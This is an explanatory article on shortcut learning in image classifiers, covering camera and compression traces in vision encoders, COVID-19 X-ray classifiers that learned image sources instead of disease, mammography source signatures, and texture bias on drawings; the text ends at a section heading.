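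These results replace those in the ICCV conference version, in which Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of each image and found that self-supervised encoders and SigLIP, a caption-trained family, retained much less about camera settings than the leading encoders. In the current version, they apply the mask after cropping instead of before, and the gaps between training methods are narrower. This reordering may explain much of the change. If an encoder's standard preparation shrinks a square picture to 256 pixels wide and keeps the central 224, a mask applied before cropping to the central 90% of the area would be 243 pixels wide and cover the entire crop.

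The researchers also compared the embeddings of FlickrExif pictures, this time without a mask. For one CLIP model, 70.0% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device, smartphone or not. The figure was between 59.0% and 70.0% for the other caption-trained encoders, and at most 58.3% for the rest. Some of this similarity may come from content, since people photograph different things with phones than with cameras.

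### When compression competes with content

A classifier might ignore a trace that its encoder retains, so Ramos and colleagues tested whether the traces do harm. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a test picture's embedding with those of the training pictures and takes a vote among the closest, with ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist. They ran five setups that used the same pictures and differed only in how the pictures were processed.

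A simplified model with one neighbour helps explain what each setup should do. Let $g$ be how much more similar the test picture is to the closest training picture of the correct class than to the closest one of any other class, when all of them share the same processing. Suppose a training picture gains $m$ in similarity if it has the same processing as the test picture. The classifier is right whenever the correct class still leads after these gains are added.

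| Setup | Same-class pictures have the test picture's processing? | Other-class pictures have it? | Lead in the model | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | yes | yes | $g$ | baseline |
| All-different | no | no | $g$ | usually slightly below baseline |
| Positives-same | yes | no | $g + m$ | higher for sensitive encoders |
| Negatives-same | no | yes | $g - m$ | lower for sensitive encoders |
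| Uniform | at random | at random | about $g$ | usually slightly below baseline |

In the negatives-same setup, the classifier misclassifies pictures where $g$ lies between 0 and $m$. As in the earlier worked example, a strong trace therefore does little harm when the content is strong enough. The uniform setup does little harm because ImageNet has about 1,200 training pictures per class. About 200 in each class will share the test picture's JPEG setting, so the closest pictures of both kinds will usually have that setting too.

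JPEG compression changed accuracy the most, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, then some label-trained ones, again mainly ConvNeXts. The accuracy of self-supervised encoders barely changed. In one example from Ramos and colleagues, using a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the correct class at baseline, compared with eight in the positives-same setup and two in the negatives-same setup.

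That example comes from one of the most sensitive encoders. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, the same team (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) later tested a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, trained on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy differed between the positives-same and negatives-same setups by only 2.7 points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing.

The all-different setup resembles an ordinary robustness test, in which researchers train on clean pictures and test on altered ones. Such a test would have shown almost no harm here, because the change affects right and wrong answers equally. The two setups that did show harm are artificial, because each test picture needs its own training set, chosen according to the picture's correct label. Ramos and colleagues call these setups extreme but argue that similar conditions could arise in practice for a particular test picture.

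### One scene, two cameras

PairCams allows a more natural test. Given a query photograph from one type of camera, the encoder has to find its partner, taken with the other type, among pictures of other scenes. Those other pictures come from the same type of camera as the query in one version of the test, and from the same type as the partner in the second.

All the encoders found the partner less often in the first version, because the wrong answers shared the query's type of camera. An encoder that was almost perfect in the second version could fall below 85% in the first. The gap was largest for caption-trained encoders. Both photographs in a pair show the same thing, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap. But the cameras differed in age as well as type, so the gap may not be due to anything peculiar to smartphones.

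Medical encoders show a similar effect. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plotted the embeddings of microscope slides in two dimensions. For every encoder but one, the slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen. The exception, UNI, still improved with an added step to make embeddings less dependent on the scanner.

The losses can be much larger when the whole source changes. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 15 encoders to identify white blood cells. On new images from the collection used for training, the classifiers scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1. On three other collections the scores dropped by 34–72%, and the encoder that had scored highest on the first collection ranked tenth on one of them. These collections came from different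 laboratories, with different stains and preparation methods, so the drop can't be attributed to the scanner alone. But simulated changes of stain did not reproduce it. The main change that Sharma and Tapadiva could measure was a shift in the average values of the embeddings, which affects a linear classifier because its boundaries are fixed after training.

### Is weak augmentation to blame?

Ramos and colleagues suggest that caption-trained encoders retain more about cameras and compression because their training includes little augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Self-supervised training depends on augmentation. A program recolours, blurs or greys each copy of a picture, and the network learns to give all the copies similar outputs. Fine detail that survives in only some copies doesn't help with this. In caption training, the network can use any detail that helps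 it pick the right caption.

To test the idea, they trained a caption-matching model on the YFCC15M dataset with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, once from scratch and once starting from a model already trained on LAION. In both cases, these augmentations greatly reduced the traces of processing and their influence on object recognition. Traces of camera settings also weakened, but by a smaller amount and not as consistently.

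This shows that augmentation can reduce the traces in a model of that kind, but not that it accounts for the differences among the 47 encoders, which also vary in training data, size and design. SigLIP fits this explanation poorly, because it retains less about JPEG compression than other caption-trained models even though its training lacks heavy augmentation. The results with corrected masking weaken the explanation a little further for camera settings, since self-supervised encoders retain those as well.

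### Links between settings and labels

Augmentation may determine whether a trace survives training, but Stojnić and colleagues argue that networks pick up traces in the first place because camera and compression settings help to predict the label or caption. They found such links in the training data. Among 40 million LAION pictures with Exif tags, those with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. In ImageNet, the link between class and JPEG setting was very weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.067 in a larger version with many more categories, and encoders trained on that version were more sensitive to processing. The two versions differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

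A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the training pictures with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each share. When the settings were unrelated to class, the JPEG setting could be predicted from the network's embeddings only slightly better than chance. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the predictions became more accurate, and the gap between the positives-same and negatives-same setups widened.

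Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed when JPEG marks were weakly linked to the classes in the training set, but fell clearly when the link was strong. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link as the training set. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's manufacturer, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. This suggests that the networks had come to rely on fine detail in general, not just on JPEG marks.

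The team built three LAION subsets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the link between camera settings and caption topics measured 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained a caption-matching model on each. The subset with the strongest link consistently produced the model that camera and processing differences misled most. But there was no clear pattern in how well the embeddings predicted the settings, so the amount of information an encoder retains does not reliably indicate how much harm that information does.

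One result fits the argument less well. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated pictures, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Although these settings could not have predicted the class, the network was about as sensitive to processing as one trained on the original ImageNet. The team proposes that the generator had copied traces from its own training photographs. A simpler possibility is that a network trained at a single setting is never trained to ignore the others.

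They also compared two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. One was the same set of augmentations as before. The other left the trained network unchanged and added a linear layer on top. A second classifier predicted the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and the researchers adjusted the layer to make its predictions as uncertain as possible while keeping the embeddings close to the originals.

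| Measurement | Chance | No remedy | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting named correctly | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing named correctly | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer named correctly | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Objects classified correctly | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Gap between positives-same and negatives-same, JPEG | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
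| The same gap for resizing | – | 4.2 points | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Gap between the two PairCams tests | – | 3.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Using both remedies almost eliminated the JPEG gap but lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points, and the JPEG setting could still be predicted from the embeddings more often than chance. The added layer also reduced the other gaps, although it was trained only on JPEG settings. Augmentation also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may have little to do with cameras, since training on grey pictures directly prepares a model for pencil drawings.

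### Shampoo bottles and five phones

In these experiments, the links between camera and class were either weak or artificial. An earlier industrial project had encountered a complete link that arose naturally. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to train a network to tell two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by the batch code printed underneath. The manufacturers used different printers, but the printed codes differed so slightly that even trained experts struggled to see it. In the original training data, the two manufacturers' bottles had been photographed with different cameras.

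The researchers took 3,090 new pictures with five phones. Four people each used every phone to photograph equal numbers of bottles from both manufacturers in one room with controlled lighting. The researchers could then create a link between phone and manufacturer by leaving pictures out. They tried five network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained every layer. The test set always contained equal numbers of pictures from each phone for each manufacturer.

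| Training set | Phones for manufacturer 1 | Phones for manufacturer 2 | Accuracy of ResNet34 | Range over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | all five | all five | 97.4% | 92.9–97.9% |
| Partial | iPhone, Samsung | iPhone, Samsung | 95.7% | 89.3–95.7% |
| Disjoint | iPhone, Samsung | Huawei, Redmi | 50.5% | 50.5–57.3% |

After disjoint training, ResNet34 assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to manufacturer 1 and almost every Huawei and Redmi picture to manufacturer 2. On pictures from the Vivo, a phone not in its training set, it was right 54% of the time and gave the two answers about equally often.

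The two reduced training sets differed in how phone was linked to label. The Vivo's novelty doesn't explain the collapse, because the partial set left out three phones and the network trained on it still did well on all of them. A shortage of pictures doesn't explain it either, because both sets contain four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer and so should be about the same size.

Jackson and colleagues then trained networks to identify the phone, to find out which cue they used. ResNet34 did this with 99.9% accuracy and learned it faster than it learned to identify the manufacturers. Random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness left its accuracy at 99.2%, and grey pictures worked about as well, so overall colour was not essential. The five network designs identified the phone with 67–95% accuracy from random squares of 32 × 32 pixels, less than a thousandth of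 the image, where guessing would give 20%. Such small squares contain fine texture but almost nothing of the lens's overall distortion.

The researchers also reduced the pictures to black-and-white masks that preserved the positions of the printed dots. Most networks could then identify the phone no better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence against lens distortion as the explanation. This test is weaker than the one with small squares, because most of the networks couldn't identify the manufacturer from the masks either, so the masks may have been too hard to learn from.

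High-frequency detail, meaning patterns that change over a few pixels, could come from the sensor or from the phone's software. Every sensor has its own fixed pattern of slightly more and less sensitive pixels, which differs from one side of the sensor to the other. But networks trained on the left halves of the pictures identified the phone from the right halves with 82–99.9% accuracy, so they can't have depended on memorising that pattern. This leaves the phone's own sharpening, filtering and compression as the most likely source. Jackson and colleagues don't consider this settled, since they lacked full details of how the phones process pictures. AlexNet and VGG16, which received shrunken pictures, did slightly better than the other networks after disjoint training, at 57.3% and 55.6%. This would be expected if shrinking had removed some of the detail that identifies a phone.

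## COVID-19 X-rays cropped from journal figures

In early 2020, many researchers trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few had access to hospital records of infected patients, so they took their positive images from one place and their negative images from another. This linked each label to an image source, just as each label in the shampoo bottle example was linked to a camera.

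### Where the images came from

Many of the positives came from GitHub-COVID, a public repository started by Cohen, Morrison and Dao. Most of its X-rays were cropped from figures in scientific publications, and the rest came from various websites. Before such an image of an image reached the repository, researchers had exported the X-ray from a hospital system, perhaps added an arrow, and sent it to a journal, which resized and compressed it. The negatives came from large hospital archives that predated the pandemic and had not gone through journal publication.

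Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe several of the resulting studies. In one, Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from the data-science site Kaggle and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle X-rays were all of children, so a classifier could have scored well by telling children from adults. A team that collected its own 250 positive and 250 negative images reported a much lower score, an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

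### Why a complete link is hard to undo

When every image from a source has the same label, the source term in the formula from the first section becomes infinite. A classifier that recognised the source could then label every training image correctly without using any information from the lungs.

The usual remedies don't help. One of them trains a network to produce features $z$ that reveal nothing about the source $s$, so that

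$$p(z \mid s{=}1) = p(z \mid s{=}0).$$

If all the positives come from source 1 and all the negatives from source 0, then $s$ and $y$ are the same variable, and the condition also means that

$$p(z \mid y{=}1) = p(z \mid y{=}0).$$

The features then contain no information about the disease either. Another remedy gives extra weight to images that break the pattern, such as positives from a hospital archive, but here there are none. Joseph Janizek, who studied these classifiers at the University of Washington, says in an account by the university's Allen School (2021) that corrections which work for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

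### Half the performance lost

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of dataset to see what a network would learn from it. They combined 408 X-rays from GitHub-COVID with 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, an archive from a single American hospital. Their text describes all 408 as positive, but a table in their preprint lists only 76.5% as positive. If the table is right, the link between source and label was nearly complete.

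They also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with positives and negatives both from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard network that some published COVID-19 classifiers used, on each dataset and tested each trained model on both.

The networks reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset used for training, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe the drop for the networks trained on journal figures as a loss of half their predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

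The researchers checked some other explanations for the loss. To see whether large networks were especially prone to learning shortcuts, they tried an older network and a simple logistic regression, which did no better on the other dataset. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because authors tend to publish X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

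### Side markers and shoulders

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left or right, whose style differed between the two sources, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in GitHub-COVID. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, although radiologists don't routinely use those areas to look for COVID-19.

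Saliency maps show where the evidence is in an image, but not which features of that region matter. The researchers therefore trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. Two more networks learned to tell the translations from real X-rays, which pushed the first two to produce more convincing ones. A penalty for failing to restore the original when an X-ray was translated there and back discouraged unnecessary changes.

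The translations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave the translated images their new label, so the changes included much of what the classifiers relied on. But the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so this test can't show which of them mattered.

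Editing one feature at a time can. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the classifier's log odds:

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | from one in a million to about 50% |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | from over 99.99% to about 99% |
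| Negative image with its shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | from about 0.001% to just under 1% |

For comparison, they exchanged 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and judging by their p-value, only four raised the negative image's score as much. The marker therefore had a direct effect on the output. But swapping it did not turn the positive image into a negative one, so the classifier must also have used other information. They edited only a few X-rays, so the results don't show how often a marker decided the classification.

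### One region, two repositories

The Valencia dataset failed even though its images came from the same region, because the positives and negatives still came from different sources. All 96,270 negatives came from PadChest, an archive from one hospital, and all 1,596 positives came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a repository that covered several hospitals and a different period. The beam entered from the patient's front in 58.1% of the positives but only 4.7% of the negatives, a difference that a network could use without relying on the lungs.

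This makes external tests harder to interpret, because a classifier may score well at a new hospital by using a shortcut that is also present in that hospital's data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam on both datasets. Shoulder position also differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the 0.70 and 0.76 too, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease.

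However, the direction of the beam is unlikely to have helped as a shortcut on both datasets. Front-entry X-rays were more common among the American negatives (40%) than among the GitHub-COVID images (26%), the reverse of the pattern in Valencia. A network that learned this cue on one dataset would have applied it in the wrong direction on the other, so shortcuts can lower an external score as well as raise it.

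### Reading the source around the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify an X-ray's source with most of the lungs hidden. They took images from GitHub-COVID, two American archives and the Kaggle collection of children's X-rays, shrank each one until its shorter side was 360 pixels, and covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. They then trained AlexNet to identify the source from the rest of the image.

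The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of sources and reached 0.999 for some. It was still above 0.92 with the contrast evened out and the images trimmed to hide their original proportions, although this version used a smaller square. These scores are a lower limit on how recognisable the sources are, because the square also hid any source cues in the middle of the image.

GitHub-COVID was the hardest source to recognise. The network correctly identified only 88 of its 144 images, probably because doctors all over the world had contributed them. The archives looked more uniform. This suggests that a COVID-19 classifier could learn what the COVID-negative archives look like and treat everything else as COVID-19.

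In another experiment that fits that idea, they trained AlexNet to separate GitHub-COVID from two of the other collections, then tested it on new GitHub-COVID images and the collection they had left out. It classified nearly every image as COVID-19. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.68 when they left out an American archive, and 0.36 to 0.42, worse than guessing, when they left out the X-rays of children.

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) tested more directly whether diagnostic classifiers rely on the source, by exchanging the sources between training and testing. One of their two collections was COVIDx, a widely used public dataset that merges several repositories. In the version they used, every negative came from a single pneumonia archive and the positives from five other repositories. The other collection,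 BIMCV, had positives and negatives from the same 11 medical centres in the Valencia region.

Four networks were trained on COVID-positive X-rays from COVIDx and negative ones from BIMCV. On new images from the same sources, the networks found 84–94% of the positives. When the test positives came from BIMCV and the negatives from COVIDx, they found 4–8%, whereas random guessing would have found half.

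In the reverse experiment, by contrast, networks trained on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives found 42–80% of the positives after the exchange, but only 30–44% of their positive answers were correct. The test set had 300 images of each class, so these figures imply that the networks labelled about 95% or more of the BIMCV negatives as COVID-19. They probably did better on the COVIDx positives because those came from different repositories than the COVIDx negatives and so didn't resemble them. Labelling every image as COVID-19 unless it looked like the COVIDx negatives would again produce this pattern.

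Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything except the lungs, which removed the side markers, arrows and shoulders. Networks trained on COVIDx still found 80–87% of the positives in new COVIDx images, about as many as before, and still did much worse on BIMCV. The markers that strongly changed the output in DeGrave's experiment were therefore not essential. The pixels inside the lungs also carried enough information about the source, which Dhont and colleagues attribute to overall differences in contrast and noise that remained after they tried to standardise the images.

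Networks trained on BIMCV alone scored lower but more consistently, finding 59–71% of the positives in new BIMCV images and 57–72% in COVIDx. The researchers considered this too low for screening. Even these networks' saliency maps rarely centred on the lungs, so consistent scores didn't guarantee that the networks used the right evidence.

### Three published classifiers in Leeds

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained three published classifiers on an earlier version of COVIDx to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They then tested each classifier on new COVIDx images, on a set they had assembled from two other public collections, and on 1,369 X-rays of patients from a hospital trust in Leeds.

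| Classifier | COVIDx | Other public data | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| Always answering "COVID-19" | – | 35% | 45% |

The last row follows from the number of images in each class. In Leeds, 611 of the 1,369 X-rays were of patients with COVID-19, so a program that labeled every X-ray COVID-19 would have matched the best of the three classifiers and scored twice as high as CoroNet.

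Harkness and colleagues found many possible source cues in COVIDx. The COVID-19 X-rays from one repository consistently had disk-shaped markers. Almost all the images of children were in the non-COVID pneumonia class. Images from one repository measured 299 × 299 pixels and those from another 1,024 × 1,024, so resizing them to a common size could leave different traces in each. In a clinical review of 500 saliency maps, the maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches typical of the disease.

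But the labels also meant different things in the different test sets, so provenance can't explain the whole drop. COVIDx took nearly all its pneumonia cases from a dataset designed for locating cloudy areas in the lungs, and it counted every such area as pneumonia. Of those 4,305 cases, only 264, or 6%, had a pneumonia label in the original archive. The rest had other labels, such as fluid around the lungs, emphysema and masses.

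The third class also differed between datasets, containing only normal X-rays in COVIDx but also including patients with lung diseases other than pneumonia in the two outside test sets. Pneumonia is easier to tell from healthy lungs than from other diseases, so even a classifier that used no source cues would have lost accuracy. Harkness and colleagues did not run a test that separates this effect from that of source cues, so DeGrave's relabelling and Dhont's exchange of sources are better evidence about provenance.

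The public test set is also weak because its COVID-19 cases came from one collection and its other cases from another, so source and label coincided there as well. The Leeds data came from a single trust, so they are a better guide to how the classifiers would perform in practice. It is unclear whether anyone used the classifiers in practice. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

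### Shortcut detectives

Dhont's masking experiment pointed to contrast and noise but did not isolate any one image property. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test for a particular cue before training a diagnostic classifier.

They began with 46,894 normal chest X-rays from before the pandemic and split them at random into two groups. They changed the sharpness of one group and trained a network, the "detective", to tell the groups apart. No image showed disease and the split was random, so sharpness was the only useful difference. They trained another detective for contrast in the same way.

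Each detective then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system, where the positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and the same months. On the unaltered images, the detectives should not separate positives from negatives, and they did not, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. This check matters because COVID-19 makes lungs cloudier, and a detective that responded to the disease would be useless. When the researchers changed the sharpness or contrast of one class, the corresponding detective separated the classes perfectly.

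They then ran the detectives on other datasets. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which are of similar size, and tested both on three outside datasets:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective (AUC) | Contrast detective (AUC) | Classifier trained on COVIDx (AUC) | Classifier trained on Henry Ford (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | – |
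| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several American institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on new Henry Ford images and almost as well on images from elsewhere. The COVIDx classifier fell from a perfect score on COVIDx images to little better than guessing on others. A network that had never been trained on a COVID-19 case could separate positives from negatives fairly well by sharpness alone in COVIDx, but not in the three sets that medical professionals had curated.

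A result near 0.5 rules out only the cue that the detective was trained to find. The three curated datasets could still contain other cues, such as the patients' ages. The comparison of the two classifiers also has more than one possible explanation, because COVIDx and the Henry Ford data differ in their patients and labels as well as their source cues.

The BIMCV result helps explain why DeGrave's Valencia dataset failed. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from the same project but paired them with negatives from another archive. Zhang and colleagues used negatives from the same hospitals and months as the positives and found no such shortcut. This suggests that the source of the positives did less harm than the lack of negatives from the same source.

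### Large hospital archives

Most large collections of chest X-rays avoid that problem, because each draws both its sick and healthy patients from one hospital or health system. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, the audit in which a network told four such collections apart almost perfectly, also tested how well diagnoses carry over from one collection to another. The auditors trained seven network designs on each collection to recognise pneumonia, an enlarged heart and four other categories, including "no finding". They used only X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back, so that its direction could not serve as a cue.

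Performance still fell in most cases, by very different amounts. Networks trained on PadChest had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on new PadChest images, 0.81 to 0.83 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.48 to 0.68 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. As in Leeds, some of the loss could come from labels that mean different things in different places. The labels in all four collections came from radiologists' reports, mostly through automatic text analysis, and two radiologists who checked 240 of the images agreed with only 49–59% of the labels. For pneumonia, they agreed with 15–45%.

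But differences in labelling method don't explain the pattern. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, used the same labelling program, yet networks trained on one did badly on the other, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70. PadChest and ChestX-ray14 used different methods on reports in different languages, and networks transferred between them much better. Differences between the patients may be part of the reason. The auditors describe the MIMIC-CXR images as intensive-care data, in which breathing tubes and chest drains are often visible and can indicate how ill a patient is.

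The auditors concluded that the pair of training and test collections mattered more than network design. That conclusion is less certain than the drop itself, because they trained each network only once. Among networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on the design.

### Mammograms on film and from digital detectors

Researchers still combine sources to get more positive cases. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when they do this for breast cancer. Screening finds few suspicious cases, so it is tempting to add confirmed ones from elsewhere.

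Their main dataset, NLBSD, consists of 5,997 digital screening exams from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious. They added abnormal cases from two other collections. CBIS-DDSM contains mammograms taken on film and scanned later, which makes them images of images. CMMD, from China, was digital from the start. All the normal exams came from NLBSD, so every training image from the other two collections was a positive.

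The researchers kept a mammography encoder frozen and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. They always tested it on the same NLBSD images:

| Training data | AUC on NLBSD |
|---|---|
| NLBSD only | 0.737 |
| NLBSD and digital positives from CMMD | 0.644 |
| NLBSD and scanned-film positives from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 |
| NLBSD and both sets of positives | 0.620 |

The decline was almost the same with scanned film as with digital images, so scanning can't be the main reason for it. The outside cases differed from the screening cases in other ways, including the patients, the equipment and how obvious the abnormalities were.

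Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that the classifier shifted from detecting abnormalities to detecting the source. The encoder's output did contain information about the source. When they trained another classifier on the same frozen encoder to identify which collection an image came from, it reached an AUC of 0.9998, even though all the images had been prepared identically.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that explanation. When they tested the classifiers on sets that included outside positives but no outside normal exams, the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. A classifier that treated an outside origin as a sign of disease should have done very well on those positives.

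Another possibility is that the outside cases crowded out the local ones. Every training batch contained exactly 20 positive images. NLBSD had only 149 suspicious exams, compared with 1,775 patients in CMMD, so most of those 20 places probably went to images from China once the researchers added them. The classifier would then have trained far less often on the kind of subtle cases that make up the NLBSD test. Fixing the number of NLBSD positives in each batch would help separate this effect from that of the source.

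## CLIP trained on photographs alone

The COVID-19 classifiers failed because the source of an image was linked to its label. Researchers often use drawings to test for a different failure, which occurs on images unlike any in the training data. People recognise a line drawing about as quickly as a photograph, but networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on drawings of the same objects. CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, did far better. It may have learned more general features of objects, or its training data may have included many drawings.

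### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image classifiers, had trouble with drawings because they relied on surface texture where people rely on shape.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly. Turning the photographs grey made little difference. When the researchers filled in each object in black, or kept only its edges, the networks did much worse than people. The networks could have failed just because silhouettes and edge drawings look unlike anything in ImageNet, so this was weak evidence about texture.

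The next test therefore used pictures that looked more natural. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

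The preference for texture came at least largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet chose shape over texture 81% of the time. In ordinary ImageNet, local detail alone is almost enough to identify the class. A network that could only add up evidence from squares of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary images. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on the repainted images, that figure fell to 10.0%.

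Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

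Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a smoothing filter reduced the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that such networks mainly use local shape, the form of small parts, and that they rely on it less when trained with modern methods.

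However, they didn't weaken the cues equally. By their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so the 80% figure doesn't show how the network would do with no texture. The disagreement matters less for drawings. A pencil sketch of a cat has no fur and reduces the ear to a few strokes, so both accounts predict that an ImageNet-trained network will struggle with it.

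### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Two test sets made it possible to measure the problem on all or part of ImageNet's class list. Wang, Ge and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) by searching Google for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names and accepting only black-and-white results. They deleted wrong images by hand and kept 50 per class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

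AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Some of its errors suggest it was matching small parts. It labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop.

ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions, covers 200 of ImageNet's classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* explains that the dataset's makers chose these classes partly because renditions of them were easy to find. Most of the images came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and the set also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of photographs of the 200 classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

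Training on ten times as much labelled data, from a larger version of ImageNet, raised the score on renditions by about one point. Distorting the training images helped more, and the best combination of distortions brought the score to 46.8%. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-Sketch, where AlexNet scored 17.6% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 10–12% for ordinary versions of the model, according to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020). Making texture less useful in training helped, but most of the gap between photographs and drawings remained.

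*The Many Faces of Robustness* also reports that training on about a billion Instagram images could help with renditions. The paper gives this result little weight because Instagram contains renditions, while ImageNet was meant to exclude them. The same objection later applied to CLIP, whose training data also contained renditions.

### CLIP's scores

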